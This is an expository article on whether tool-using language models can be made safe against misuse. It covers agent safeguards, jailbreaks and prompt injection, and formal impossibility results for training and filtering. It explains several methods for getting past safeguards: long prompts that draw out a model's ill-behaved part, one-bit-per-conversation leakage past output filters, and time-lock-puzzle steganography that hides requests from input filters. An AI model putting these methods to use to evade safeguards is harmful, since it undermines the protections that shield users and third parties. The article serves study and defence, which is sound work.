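# Can a General-Purpose Language Model with Tool Access Be Made Safe Against Misuse?

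## What would it mean for a tool-using model to be safe?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers train it on an enormous body of text until it can estimate how likely each token is to come next in any passage. To produce an answer, software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the model again on the longer passage, repeating this until the answer is complete. Further training adjusts these probabilities so that the model follows instructions and declines certain requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use models of this kind.

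Such models are general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses the term for models that can perform a variety of tasks rather than specialising in one function or domain. It also distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

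Many general-purpose language models now have tool access, which means they can call outside programs, such as a browser, a code runner or an email account, and read what those programs return. People can misuse a model without tools by asking it for help with a fraud, but a model with tools can also carry out part of the fraud itself. Whether anyone can make such a model safe against misuse depends a good deal on what "safe" means.

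### How text becomes action

A model can open an email only by producing text that another program treats as a request to open it. *How tool use works*, a programmers' guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract. The programmer supplies a list of tools and the required form of each tool's inputs. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. Ordinary software then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

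The mechanism is easy to see in a format that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* gives an example in which a user asks for the share price of General Motors. The model writes a specially formatted block of text naming a function that looks up ticker symbols. A program intercepts the block, runs the function and pastes the answer back in. The model then writes another block to request the price.

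An agent is a model run in a loop like this one, in which it plans, calls tools, reads the results and continues until a task is done. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write each turn of the loop as

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

Here a_t is the action at step t, f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} is the record of all earlier actions and their results, and M_t is what the system has stored from earlier sessions. The action changes something outside the model, and the resulting observation is added to the record. The sign ~ marks a random draw, so an agent that behaved well on one run may behave differently on the next with the same input. Everything to the right of the bar can influence the action, including text from a stranger's web page.

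Suppose a user asks an agent to read a colleague's email about a museum visit, look up the opening hours and send a reply. A safeguard, which is any measure intended to stop a model from helping with harm, could act at every step.

| Step | What happens | Where a safeguard could act |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The program passes the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's request to the model | The company can check who the user is; a filter can inspect the request; the model can decline |
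| Reading the email | The model asks for the message; the program opens it and adds its text to the conversation | The program can restrict the agent to one mailbox; a filter can scan the text for planted instructions |
| Searching the web | The model writes a query; the program runs it and returns pages | The program can limit which sites the agent reaches; a filter can scan the pages |
| Sending the reply | The model proposes a recipient and a text | A checker can compare both with the original request; the user can confirm before anything goes out |
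| Closing message | The model reports that the reply has gone | A filter can inspect the answer; the company can review its logs and close accounts |

The moment between a proposed tool call and its execution is especially useful to a defender because the call has not yet had any effect. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate checker that tests each proposed call at that point. It checks whether the assistant's role permits the tool, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether details such as the email recipient match that request. The checker never sees the raw email or web page, so an instruction planted there cannot reach it directly.

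Checking only the agent's final message would miss much of what the agent did. If it had sent the colleague's email to a stranger, that message could still read "I have replied about the museum". Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, that a safe final response does not guarantee safe tool use. More than one company is responsible for the earlier steps. According to Anthropic, most tool calls go to tools that the customer's own software runs. The model's maker can train it and filter its inputs and outputs, but the customer decides what the email program will send.

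### Two kinds of attacker

Everyone in the museum example means well. In other cases, there is an attacker, who may be the user, asking the agent to help break into a company's network, for example. The attacker may also be a third party who never talks to the agent but plants an instruction in an email or web page, hoping the agent will read and obey it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) makes the same distinction in its classification of attacks on AI, and adds that the user is often the victim in the third-party case.

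An attacker may be the user or a third party, and measures that work against one can be worthless against the other. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a particular file, which may be routine cleaning or sabotage depending on who gave it and why. A safeguard against third parties can check whether the user wanted the action, but a malicious user's request would pass that check.

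The defender then has to judge the request itself, which may not show whether the user intends harm. Finding a flaw in software, for example, is a dual-use task, meaning that both legitimate users and attackers can use the result. A company can respond with trusted access, which means giving sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity or purpose it has checked.

Each threat has a characteristic attack. In a jailbreak, someone, normally the user, prompts a model in a way that gets past its safeguards. In a prompt injection, the model reads material containing a hidden instruction and obeys it as if its user had given it. NIST attributes this weakness to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel, and compares it to a decades-old attack on databases in which text entered as data runs as a command. NIST, Siu and Ying also speak of "direct" prompt injection when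 the user overrides the developer's instructions, but keeping the term for planted instructions avoids confusing the user with whoever planted them.

### What a jailbreak has to get past

Refusal training shifts a model's probabilities so that it is likely to respond to a harmful request with a refusal. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that inspects inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. Companies combine the two with monitoring and limits on access. In this approach, which engineers call defence in depth, each safeguard is imperfect, but an attacker must defeat all of them. How much protection the combination adds depends on whether the layers fail independently. NIST warns that a detection system's failures may be correlated with those of the model it monitors, in which case one trick can defeat both.

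Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) grades jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that the classifier was blocking out of caution and that are very unlikely to do harm. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, and a defence tested only against ready-made attacks has not had a hard test.

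### Why generality and tools both matter

A narrow system can be safe because its designer can list every permitted output. If a program only assigns customers' letters to one of six departments, the worst a hostile letter can cause is a delivery to the wrong department. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, whose value lies in serving requests that nobody foresaw. Its safeguards have to assess each request as it comes, across everything the model understands. NIST describes a class of jailbreaks that exploit this breadth, using inputs that safety training never covered but that the model can still follow.

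Tools make each misjudgement more dangerous. An attacker who jailbreaks a chatbot gets text and must still act on it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says that jailbreaking an agent unlocks its full ability to use its tools for as long as the compromised session lasts. The agent might then run code or copy files out. Tools also let third parties plant instructions in what the model reads, which they can't do when it reads only its user's messages.

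These questions became practical on 23 March 2023, when OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services through plugins. In *ChatGPT plugins*, the company wrote that language models on their own can only "emit text", and that another process has to follow any instructions in that text. The first plugins came from firms such as Expedia, Slack and Zapier, and OpenAI itself supplied a browser and a code runner. Its testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent email, perform prompt injection and bypass safety restrictions. OpenAI therefore let its browser fetch pages but not submit forms, ran generated code without an internet connection, and started with a small group of users.

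A day later the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) questioned these limits on Twitter, pointing out that OpenAI had cut its code runner off from the internet for safety while partnering with Zapier, which let ChatGPT execute over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. Third-party attacks were also being demonstrated. Three weeks before the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) had reported a demonstration in which an instruction planted on a website set Microsoft's Bing Chat to work extracting the visitor's personal information. Within months of the launch, Willison reported that Johann Rehberger had demonstrated a working attack on ChatGPT plugins, in which a visit to a web page exposed the user's private data.

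Some of the unease came from inside OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led its alignment team, asked about the rush to build language models into the whole economy, "can we pause and think whether it is wise to do so?" Willison reprinted the remark that April, which was about language models in general and did not mention plugins. OpenAI, however, noted that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas, which suggests that withholding plugins would not have kept models from using tools. The company has since retired plugins, but the tools available to models have grown more powerful. Anthropic now publishes ready-made formats that let a model run commands on a computer, edit files and control a browser or a whole desktop.

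### Three standards of safety

People who ask whether a tool-using model is safe may have any of three standards in mind, and a model can meet one while failing another.

The strictest definition of safety is that no prompt ever succeeds in misusing the model. One working jailbreak shows that a model fails this standard, and testing cannot prove that a model meets it because there are far more possible prompts than anyone could test.

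A more modest standard is that successful attacks should be rare and hard or expensive to carry out. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or attacked tasks that achieve the attacker's goal. The distinction matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A low rate per attempt is therefore good protection against someone who tries twice, but not against someone who can automate attempts, unless each attempt costs money or risks getting the attacker's account closed.

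The remaining standard is added risk, or how much deployment adds to what attackers can already do. A model that anyone can jailbreak might meet this standard if the jailbreak yields only what a search engine would, but a model might fail it even though almost nobody can jailbreak it, if one success gives the attacker something unavailable anywhere else.

Anthropic appealed to all three when it announced the return of Claude Fable 5, which it had withdrawn in June 2026 after a reported jailbreak. It wrote that full robustness to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" for any AI model, that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks very hard to produce, and that weaker models could find the same software flaws that the reported jailbreak had exposed. Each claim can be true without the others, and only the last is relevant to whether this jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

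Anthropic has tried to measure added risk in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. The scale scores "capability gain", or how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. A score of zero makes the finding informational only, however easy the jailbreak is to use. The scale gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have scored high, but the same behaviour scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

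The baseline therefore moves, which is a weakness of the standard as well as a strength. Each powerful model released to the public adds to what attackers can "already do", which makes the next release look harmless by comparison. The standard is also poorly suited to prompt injection. An agent with access to someone's email may give a stranger a new way in, even if its model is no more capable than its rivals.

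The central dispute is largely about which standard of safety to apply. According to the impossibility thesis, a model general enough to serve unforeseen requests will always have some prompt that makes it behave harmfully, and no filter can catch every such prompt. Several researchers offer formal proofs of these claims. Tools turn these failures into actions, so on this view no general-purpose model with tools can be reliably safe against misuse.

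Partial control limits what a system does or how often it fails, without guaranteeing that it never fails. Its proponents reply that the proofs rule out only perfect safety and leave open how often a system fails, how hard it is for an attacker to cause a failure and how much damage a failure does. They think partial control can bring the risk low enough if it covers the model, its tools and its users together.

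## Can training put harmful behaviour out of reach?

Refusal training makes a model unlikely to help with a harmful request. The impossibility thesis depends on the further claim that some prompt will always get the model to help, however it is trained. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this claim. The proof concerns only the trained model and what a long enough prompt can make it do.

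### A small weight and a long prompt

A language model learns from text of every kind, some of it polite and honest and some of it abusive or fraudulent. Wolf and colleagues therefore treat the trained model as a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P, the model's probability distribution over text, is a mixture of a well-behaved part, P₊, and an ill-behaved part, P₋. The weight α is the share that P₋ has before anyone types a prompt. Every sentence is assumed to have a true score between −1 and +1 on some scale, such as politeness, and a model is judged by the average score of the sentences it produces. P₋ must average no higher than some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. In these terms, safety training works by shrinking α.

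A prompt can undo that work because the model continues whatever text it receives. If the text so far looks like something P₋ would write, the continuation probably will too. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. After a prompt s, the odds that the next sentence comes from the ill-behaved part are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Training makes α tiny, but the attacker chooses s, and can choose text that P₋ would be far more likely to produce than P₊.

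The distinguishability, β, measures how quickly this works. Each sentence drawn from P₋ adds at least β nats, on average, to the natural logarithm of the odds, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Formally, β is a lower bound on how far apart the two parts' predictions of the next sentence are, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The theorem holds for any α above zero, however small. For every positive ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and a length of

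(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences is enough.

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence adds 1 nat. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so about 14 sentences bring the two parts to even odds. To get within 0.1 of γ, the attacker needs 18. If the developer trains the model further and cuts α a thousandfold, to one in a billion, even odds take about 21 sentences. That is 7 more, or about one extra paragraph.

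Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If the developer puts a standing instruction to behave well before every prompt, the attack length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. If software draws 100 answers and keeps the best-behaved one, that length grows by ln 100 nats, or fewer than 5 sentences if each sentence supplies 1 nat. In a conversation, the model's polite refusals count as evidence for P₊, so an attacker who starts with short messages has to write more in total than one who sends everything at once.

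### What happened with Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. Nobody knows how to extract P₋ from a real model, so they made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy (training it further) on a small set of statements that displayed a bad trait, such as disagreeableness or hostility to immigration. They had the copy write ten prompts of at least ten sentences each, fed these to the original model, sampled 32 replies after each sentence and labelled the replies by hand.

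The original model still gave only good replies after one sentence. Its behaviour broke down after about three, as the formula predicted from the fitted values of α and β. Estimates of ln(1/α) across the experiments ranged from 18 to 30, so α lies between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. An instruction to behave well delayed the breakdown by about one sentence.

Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times smaller in the version of Llama 2 without safety training. This suggests that safety training may make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to single out. If so, the second effect could cancel much of the benefit of the first. For example, if training lowers α from one in a hundred to one in ten billion but raises β from 1 to 5, reaching even odds of bad behaviour still takes 4.6 sentences, the same as before training. They leave the effect as a conjecture, and two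 traits in one family of models are weak evidence for it.

The experiment supports the mechanism better than it supports any conclusion about dangerous help. The traits tested were manners and opinions, and the researchers judged only the first sentence of each reply. The format of the prompts also mattered. The text that made the original model misbehave came from a copy that had learned to separate its statements with the markers Llama 2 uses to set off a user's turn. When given similar statements from another copy, separated by plain line breaks, the original model stayed so well behaved that the researchers used it as their stand-in for P₊.

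### A similar result by counting answers

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They split each prompt into a concept, which is the information the user wants, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker keeps the concept and varies the query, for instance by setting the request in an imaginary world. The model counts as jailbroken on a harmful concept if its harmful answers have a combined probability of at least some small p, since an attacker could then expect one after about 1/p attempts.

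They assume that rewording can shift the model's distribution over answers by up to a distance ε. Such an attacker finds a jailbreak with probability at least

1 − D × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which approaches 1 as its argument grows, and a increases with the proportion of harmful answers among the n. Any harmful answer can be worded in a great many ways, so n is large and even a small ε has a large effect. D (γ_s in the paper) measures how densely training has packed models into the safest region, relative to an even spread over all possible distributions.

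The strength of the bound depends heavily on D. Suppose the term 1 − Φ is one in a million. The attacker then succeeds with probability at least 99.9% if D is 1,000, but if D is a million the bound drops to zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Safety training aims to concentrate models in the safe region, and Su and colleagues argue, without measuring D, that it can't go far enough. Harmful answers greatly outnumber the safe ones that a developer can write by hand, and the usual training method penalises a model for drifting far from its earlier version, which had already learned the harmful answers.

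They used this diagnosis to improve the method. For harmful prompts only, their modified penalty compares the model's response with an earlier version's response to a safer wording of the prompt. They then tried eleven kinds of attack, from plain requests to automated search. Averaged over the attacks, the success rate per task fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark (HarmBench) and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another (AdvBench). The model's helpfulness score fell only slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. Most of the attacks that had worked before still worked.

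### Accuracy against security

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) address a different subject in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, despite the still broader claim in its title. By security they mean keeping the training data private and resisting poisoning, in which malicious contributors plant bad material in that data. They argue that accurate models have to memorise huge amounts of text by very different people, and that among such varied material a malicious contribution looks much like an honest one.

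Their mathematics concerns averages because training repeatedly averages the changes that each contributor's data would make to the model. If f of N contributors are malicious and no contribution lies further than Δ from the centre, no method can guarantee a squared error of f²Δ²/2(N − f)² or less. The proof constructs a set of contributions in which either of two groups could be the honest one. The groups have different averages, so any single estimate must be far from one of them.

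El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that, with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one malicious contributor in a thousand, no one can guarantee a squared error below about a million. Spread evenly, that is an error of only about a thousandth per parameter, where typical values are near one, but an attacker could concentrate the error where it does the most harm.

A developer who trains on text from millions of strangers therefore can't fully vouch for what the model has learned, though none of this shows that a harmful prompt must exist. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can resist poisoning when most contributors are honest and their data are alike, but they think there is too little trustworthy text to train an accurate model. In the training data for one large Google model, 4% came from Wikipedia, 13% from books and half from social media conversations.

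### How much rests on the assumptions

The proof by Wolf and colleagues needs an α above zero, which is a stronger assumption than that the model gives every possible text some probability, as all language models do. A model might have a one in a thousand chance of writing a bad sentence, whatever came before. Its chance of writing ten in a row would be 10⁻³⁰, and of a hundred in a row 10⁻³⁰⁰. If part of the model reliably kept behaving badly, the total probability of these long bad texts would stay above some fixed level, but here it falls towards zero as they get longer. This model therefore has no ill-behaved part in the sense the proof requires, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

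The theorem assumes that bad text makes more bad text likely. Real models tend to behave this way. They pick up patterns from the prompt and continue them, which researchers call in-context learning, and the proof builds on an earlier theory of it. In-context learning is also a large part of why one model can serve requests that nobody foresaw, so a developer can't simply remove it. Training might still teach a model to treat a user's text as somebody else's words, which it doesn't have to continue in the same way. Llama 2 held steady when the statements came with plain line breaks, which suggests that this can partly work.

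Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that harmful answers survive safety training. They put 100 harmful requests to four small open models. When the models always produced the most likely token, none gave a harmful answer. The researchers then followed the likely alternatives at each token and had another model judge the resulting continuations. Harmful continuations had a probability of 0.002 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.004 in two Qwen models and 0.211 in Mistral 7B. These are probabilities given a harmful request, so they aren't estimates of α. But they support the assumption, which Su and colleagues also make, that training makes harmful answers less likely without eliminating them.

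Wolf and colleagues show that their argument still holds if the gain per sentence shrinks slowly as the prompt grows, instead of staying constant, but the prompt then has to be longer. A short calculation shows how much longer, assuming the first sentence always adds 1 nat.

| Gain from the k-th sentence | Sentences to even odds, α = one in a million | Sentences to even odds, α = one in a billion |
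|---|---|---|
| 1 nat every time | 14 | 21 |
| 1/√k nats | 58 | 123 |
| 1/k nats | about 560,000 | about 560 million |
| Half the previous gain | never | never |

If the kth sentence of an attacker's prompt adds 1/k nats, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer makes the required prompt a thousand times longer, so training is an excellent defence. If the first sentence adds 1 nat and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never passes 2 nats, and no prompt can succeed when more than that is needed. In the Llama 2 measurements, the gain stayed around 20 nats per sentence, but the prompts were short and the measurements used stand-ins for both parts of the model.

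Real prompts also have a maximum length, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting it could in theory serve as a guardrail. But at 1 nat per sentence, a model that accepts a thousand sentences would need an α below 10⁻⁴³⁴ to keep P₋ from reaching even odds, and many models accept far more text than that. Tool access makes a tight limit even less practical, because an agent's prompt grows with every page and email its tools return.

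The attacker also has to find the prompt. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model and used it to write the prompts, but someone attacking a model that runs only on a company's servers usually has to search by trial and error, while the company may be watching. The company can also put a separate filter around the model. The theorem doesn't cover filters, though other impossibility proofs do.

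Perhaps the theorem's most important limit is that it covers only a model's behavioural tendencies. A prompt that brings out the ill-behaved part cannot extract information the model lacks. An obvious reply to the whole argument is therefore to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning, or filter the training data so that the model never acquires it. Unlearning has a poor record against people who can modify the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing methods with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. A likely reason, which the paper takes from earlier work, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin wrapper over a model's abilities and leaves them intact underneath.

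They tested filtering instead, by training several models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters each. They tried to keep out knowledge that served as a harmless proxy for what someone planning a biological attack might need. Another language model drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 papers on the subject. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The stricter version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed some of them during the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

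The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the proxy knowledge, and scored no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer without being shown the others. The researchers saw no loss of general knowledge. This is slightly at odds with the trade-off El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe, although removing one topic from a large body of text is much less demanding than vouching for every contributor to it.

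The filtered models also resisted tampering when the researchers fine-tuned them on the kind of papers the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The researchers estimate that this beats earlier methods by more than a factor of ten. One earlier method, circuit breaking, trains a model further to scramble its own internal activity whenever it processes harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it restored none of the missing biology knowledge to the filtered models.

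O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone with that hardware could train for longer. The researchers think good data would be harder to get than computing power, and point out that the proxy datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The models were also weak. The unfiltered one was trained only until it got half the questions right on the standard four-choice test, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers removed the easily guessed questions for their own tests, but even the unfiltered model had little of the knowledge that filtering is meant to keep out. These experiments can't show whether filtering works as well on a far more capable model, which might infer missing facts from the biology it still knows.

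### When the missing facts come back in the prompt

The most telling experiment for a model with tool access is one in which O'Brien and colleagues gave models back the knowledge they lacked. They had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for someone who had the abstract. Models saw only the question in the closed-book test and were also given the abstract in the open-book test.

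The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A search tool also puts its results in the prompt, so a filtered model with a browser can look up much of what its developer left out of the training data. Circuit breaking had the opposite strength and weakness. It impaired a model's use of the dangerous material even when the answer was in the prompt, but fine-tuning undid it.

| Test by O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
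|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Holds | Holds |
| Fine-tuning on the missing biology | Holds for up to 10,000 steps | Gives way far sooner |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Holds | Gives way quickly |
| Source supplied in the prompt | Gives way | Holds |
| Fine-tuning, with the source supplied | Gives way | Gives way |

Each of the two methods stops some attacks that the other misses, but every combination the researchers tried failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the source. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse to let strangers fine-tune it, but once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model and supply the source.

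How much the search tool matters depends on the standard of safety. O'Brien and colleagues note that if the tool can find a paper, the user could have found it without the model, so the added risk may be small. This argument is fair when the danger lies in a single fact, but weaker when it lies in understanding and combining many papers, which is where an expert assistant is most useful. The open-book test doesn't decide between these cases, because the researchers wrote questions that anyone could answer from one abstract. It showed that a filtered model can understand an abstract, but didn't test whether the model could turn fifty papers into a workable plan.

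A company that controls its model could make use of the same gap. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model without the sensitive material, keeping that material in a separate database, and connecting the database only for users the company trusts. A vaccine researcher would then get help that draws on the sensitive material, while an anonymous user would not. This is a form of trusted access, and it works only to the extent that the material is hard to find on the open web.

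### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups whose safety-trained models sometimes became easier to attack after toxic and otherwise harmful text was filtered out of the training data. They explain that filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not propensities such as rudeness or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, which require no particular facts. If they are right, filtering leaves the ill-behaved part of the mixture in place and makes it less knowledgeable.

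Some of biology fits this description well. How a particular virus came to spread through the air is a finding reported in specific papers, and a model that has never read them will struggle to guess it. The fit is imperfect because the benchmark behind these experiments also covers viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. A model that knew nothing about viral vectors would be less useful to those doctors.

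Filtering training data works much less well for hacking. A filter could remove precise knowledge, such as the details of a known flaw in a particular program, though a search tool could bring it back. The rest of hacking is a skill, which consists largely of reading code closely, noticing where a program trusts input that it shouldn't, and writing something to test the suspicion. Programmers do all of this when they fix bugs, so a model can learn it from ordinary code, bug reports and textbooks. A filter would leave the skill mostly intact unless it also removed this material, which would ruin the model as a programmer. Tools also help more with hacking than with biology, because an agent with a code runner can try an attack, read the error message and try again, whereas a plan for a biological experiment still needs a laboratory.

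O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology, so the case against filtering out hacking is inferred from their explanation rather than tested. If the inference is correct, a developer who wants a model that programs well has to accept that it could also attack software, and must rely on refusals and on safeguards outside the model.

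## Can a filter catch every harmful request?

A filter is a program outside the model that checks prompts (an input filter) or answers (an output filter) and blocks or passes them. Most filters are classifiers, but some rewrite a suspicious prompt and pass on the new version. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a company can easily update the filter and leave the model as it is.

The proof by Wolf and colleagues doesn't cover filters, which could block the long prompt it relies on. Other researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail too. Their arguments come from computability theory, cryptography, topology and mathematical logic, and some prove far more than others.

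### Programs that no filter can predict

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of rule that a filter might enforce. A syntactic rule restricts the text itself, such as a ban on certain words. A semantic rule restricts what the text means or does, such as a ban on explaining how to commit a crime. Companies mostly care about meaning. But models also read and write computer programs, and mathematicians have known since 1953 that no algorithm can perfectly enforce semantic rules on programs.

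Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs do. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

Suppose, for example, that a filter could always determine whether a program deletes the user's files. For any harmless calculation Q, we could write a program that runs Q and, if Q finishes, deletes the files. The filter could then determine whether Q finishes by checking whether this program deletes the files. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every calculation, so no such filter can exist.

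This matters for prompts because a prompt can contain a program, or instructions that work like one. If a user supplies scrambled text and rules for unscrambling it, an input filter has to work out what the rules will produce, and in general it can only do that by carrying them out.

The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues accept, it does not strictly apply to real machines. They point to antivirus software as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. The theorem also rules out only a filter that judges every program correctly, whether harmful or harmless. A designer can instead build one that allows only programs it can show to be safe, perhaps because they have no access to files, and blocks the rest. Such a filter would catch every harmful program but also block many harmless ones.

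### Answers in disguise

Glukhov and colleagues have a second theorem, about output filters, that doesn't assume unlimited memory. Anyone who can decode an encoded fraud manual can still use it, so a filter that must block a text must also block every encoded version that the user can decode. The theorem assumes that the model can apply any reversible encoding the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which encoding the user has chosen.

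Suppose the filter permits a soup recipe and forbids the fraud manual. Some reversible encoding turns the manual into the recipe. The filter cannot rule out that the user asked for that encoding, so it must block the recipe too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted answer, so a filter that follows the rule consistently must forbid everything or permit everything.

However, an attacker would already need to have the manual to choose an encoding that turns it into a particular recipe. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that a real attacker needs an encoding that works on an answer they don't yet know. Encryption is one, but its output usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can block.

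Even in the worst case for the user, where the filter permits only two different replies, the model can still reveal a forbidden answer. The user lets one reply stand for 0 and the other for 1, and has the model give the answer one bit at a time, in separate conversations. An answer of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 16,000 conversations. The method refutes any claim of perfect secrecy, but that many conversations would stand out in a company's logs.

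The encoding theorem does not apply to a filter that checks the prompt together with the answer, because the prompt contains the instructions for disguising the answer. But such a filter must still work out what complicated instructions will do, which is an undecidable problem. Glukhov and colleagues set aside methods that inspect the model's internal activity. The one filter they consider fully checkable permits only prompts and answers from an approved list, which reduces the model to a large lookup table. They conclude that companies should treat misuse as a security problem and control it with access rules and user monitoring, especially because an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless parts.

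*Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, 2024), a self-described work in progress, argues that some models can have no accurate jailbreak detector. It imagines the most powerful model that anyone can still jailbreak. Adding an accurate detector would produce a more powerful model, which is a contradiction. But the contradiction may only mean that there is no most powerful model that can be jailbroken, just as there is no largest number. And if the detector were perfect, nobody could jailbreak the improved model, so the original could still be the most powerful one that can be jailbroken.

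They also claim that a model can't catch every jailbreak of a second model that is at least as good as it at everything and better at something. As an illustration, they had three models judge one another's answers to three jailbreaks in Tamil. GPT-4o judged seven of the nine answers correctly, a version of Llama 2 with extra training in Tamil judged two correctly, and ordinary Llama 2, which understood little Tamil, judged none correctly. Nine answers are very little evidence. The claim also doesn't cover the filters that matter most, because a small classifier trained only to spot jailbreaks may be better at that task than the large model it protects.

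### A puzzle that takes too long for the filter

Cryptographers have a more rigorous version of the idea that a model can understand what its filter cannot. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that, for some models, any input filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Companies use filters smaller than their models because a filter of the same size would add delay and cost. The paper gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters and is far smaller than models such as GPT-5.

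The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed one in 1996 that works by repeated squaring. To make a tiny version, multiply the primes 7 and 11 to get 77. Then start with 2 and square it six times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77:

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

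The solution is 16. Someone who knows only the number 77 has to do the six squarings in order, because each one starts from the result of the last. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes, 7 and 11, and can take a shortcut. Six squarings raise 2 to the power of 2⁶, or 64. The maker can use Euler's theorem to replace the exponent 64 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16.

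The shortcut saves almost no work with numbers this small, and anyone can see that 77 is 7 times 11. With primes of about 300 digits and a billion squarings, the maker needs a few thousand steps while everyone else needs the full billion. Extra computers don't help, because the steps can't run at the same time.

Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an innocent one:

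1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts the harmful request, with the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. The attacker converts the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random.
3. A text generator, which would normally use random bits to choose among likely words, uses this string instead and writes an innocent prompt, such as a request for a poem.
4. The model that receives the prompt works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

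A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the string from truly random bits. It therefore can't distinguish the resulting prompt from the generator's other prompts, and could block it only by blocking innocent users too.

A single word may not be enough to recover the random bits used to choose it. For example, if a word has a probability of 3/4, the generator needs two random bits to decide whether to use it, and three of the four possible pairs lead to that word. The construction carries the leftover uncertainty into the choice of the next word, so that a reader of the whole prompt can recover every bit.

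### What the cryptographic proof assumes

Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist, so someone may yet find a faster way to do the squarings. A quantum computer could break the version that Rivest and colleagues proposed, though newer versions rest on problems that may be hard even for quantum computers. There must also be a great many possible innocent prompts, or the generator would have too few choices in which to hide the bits.

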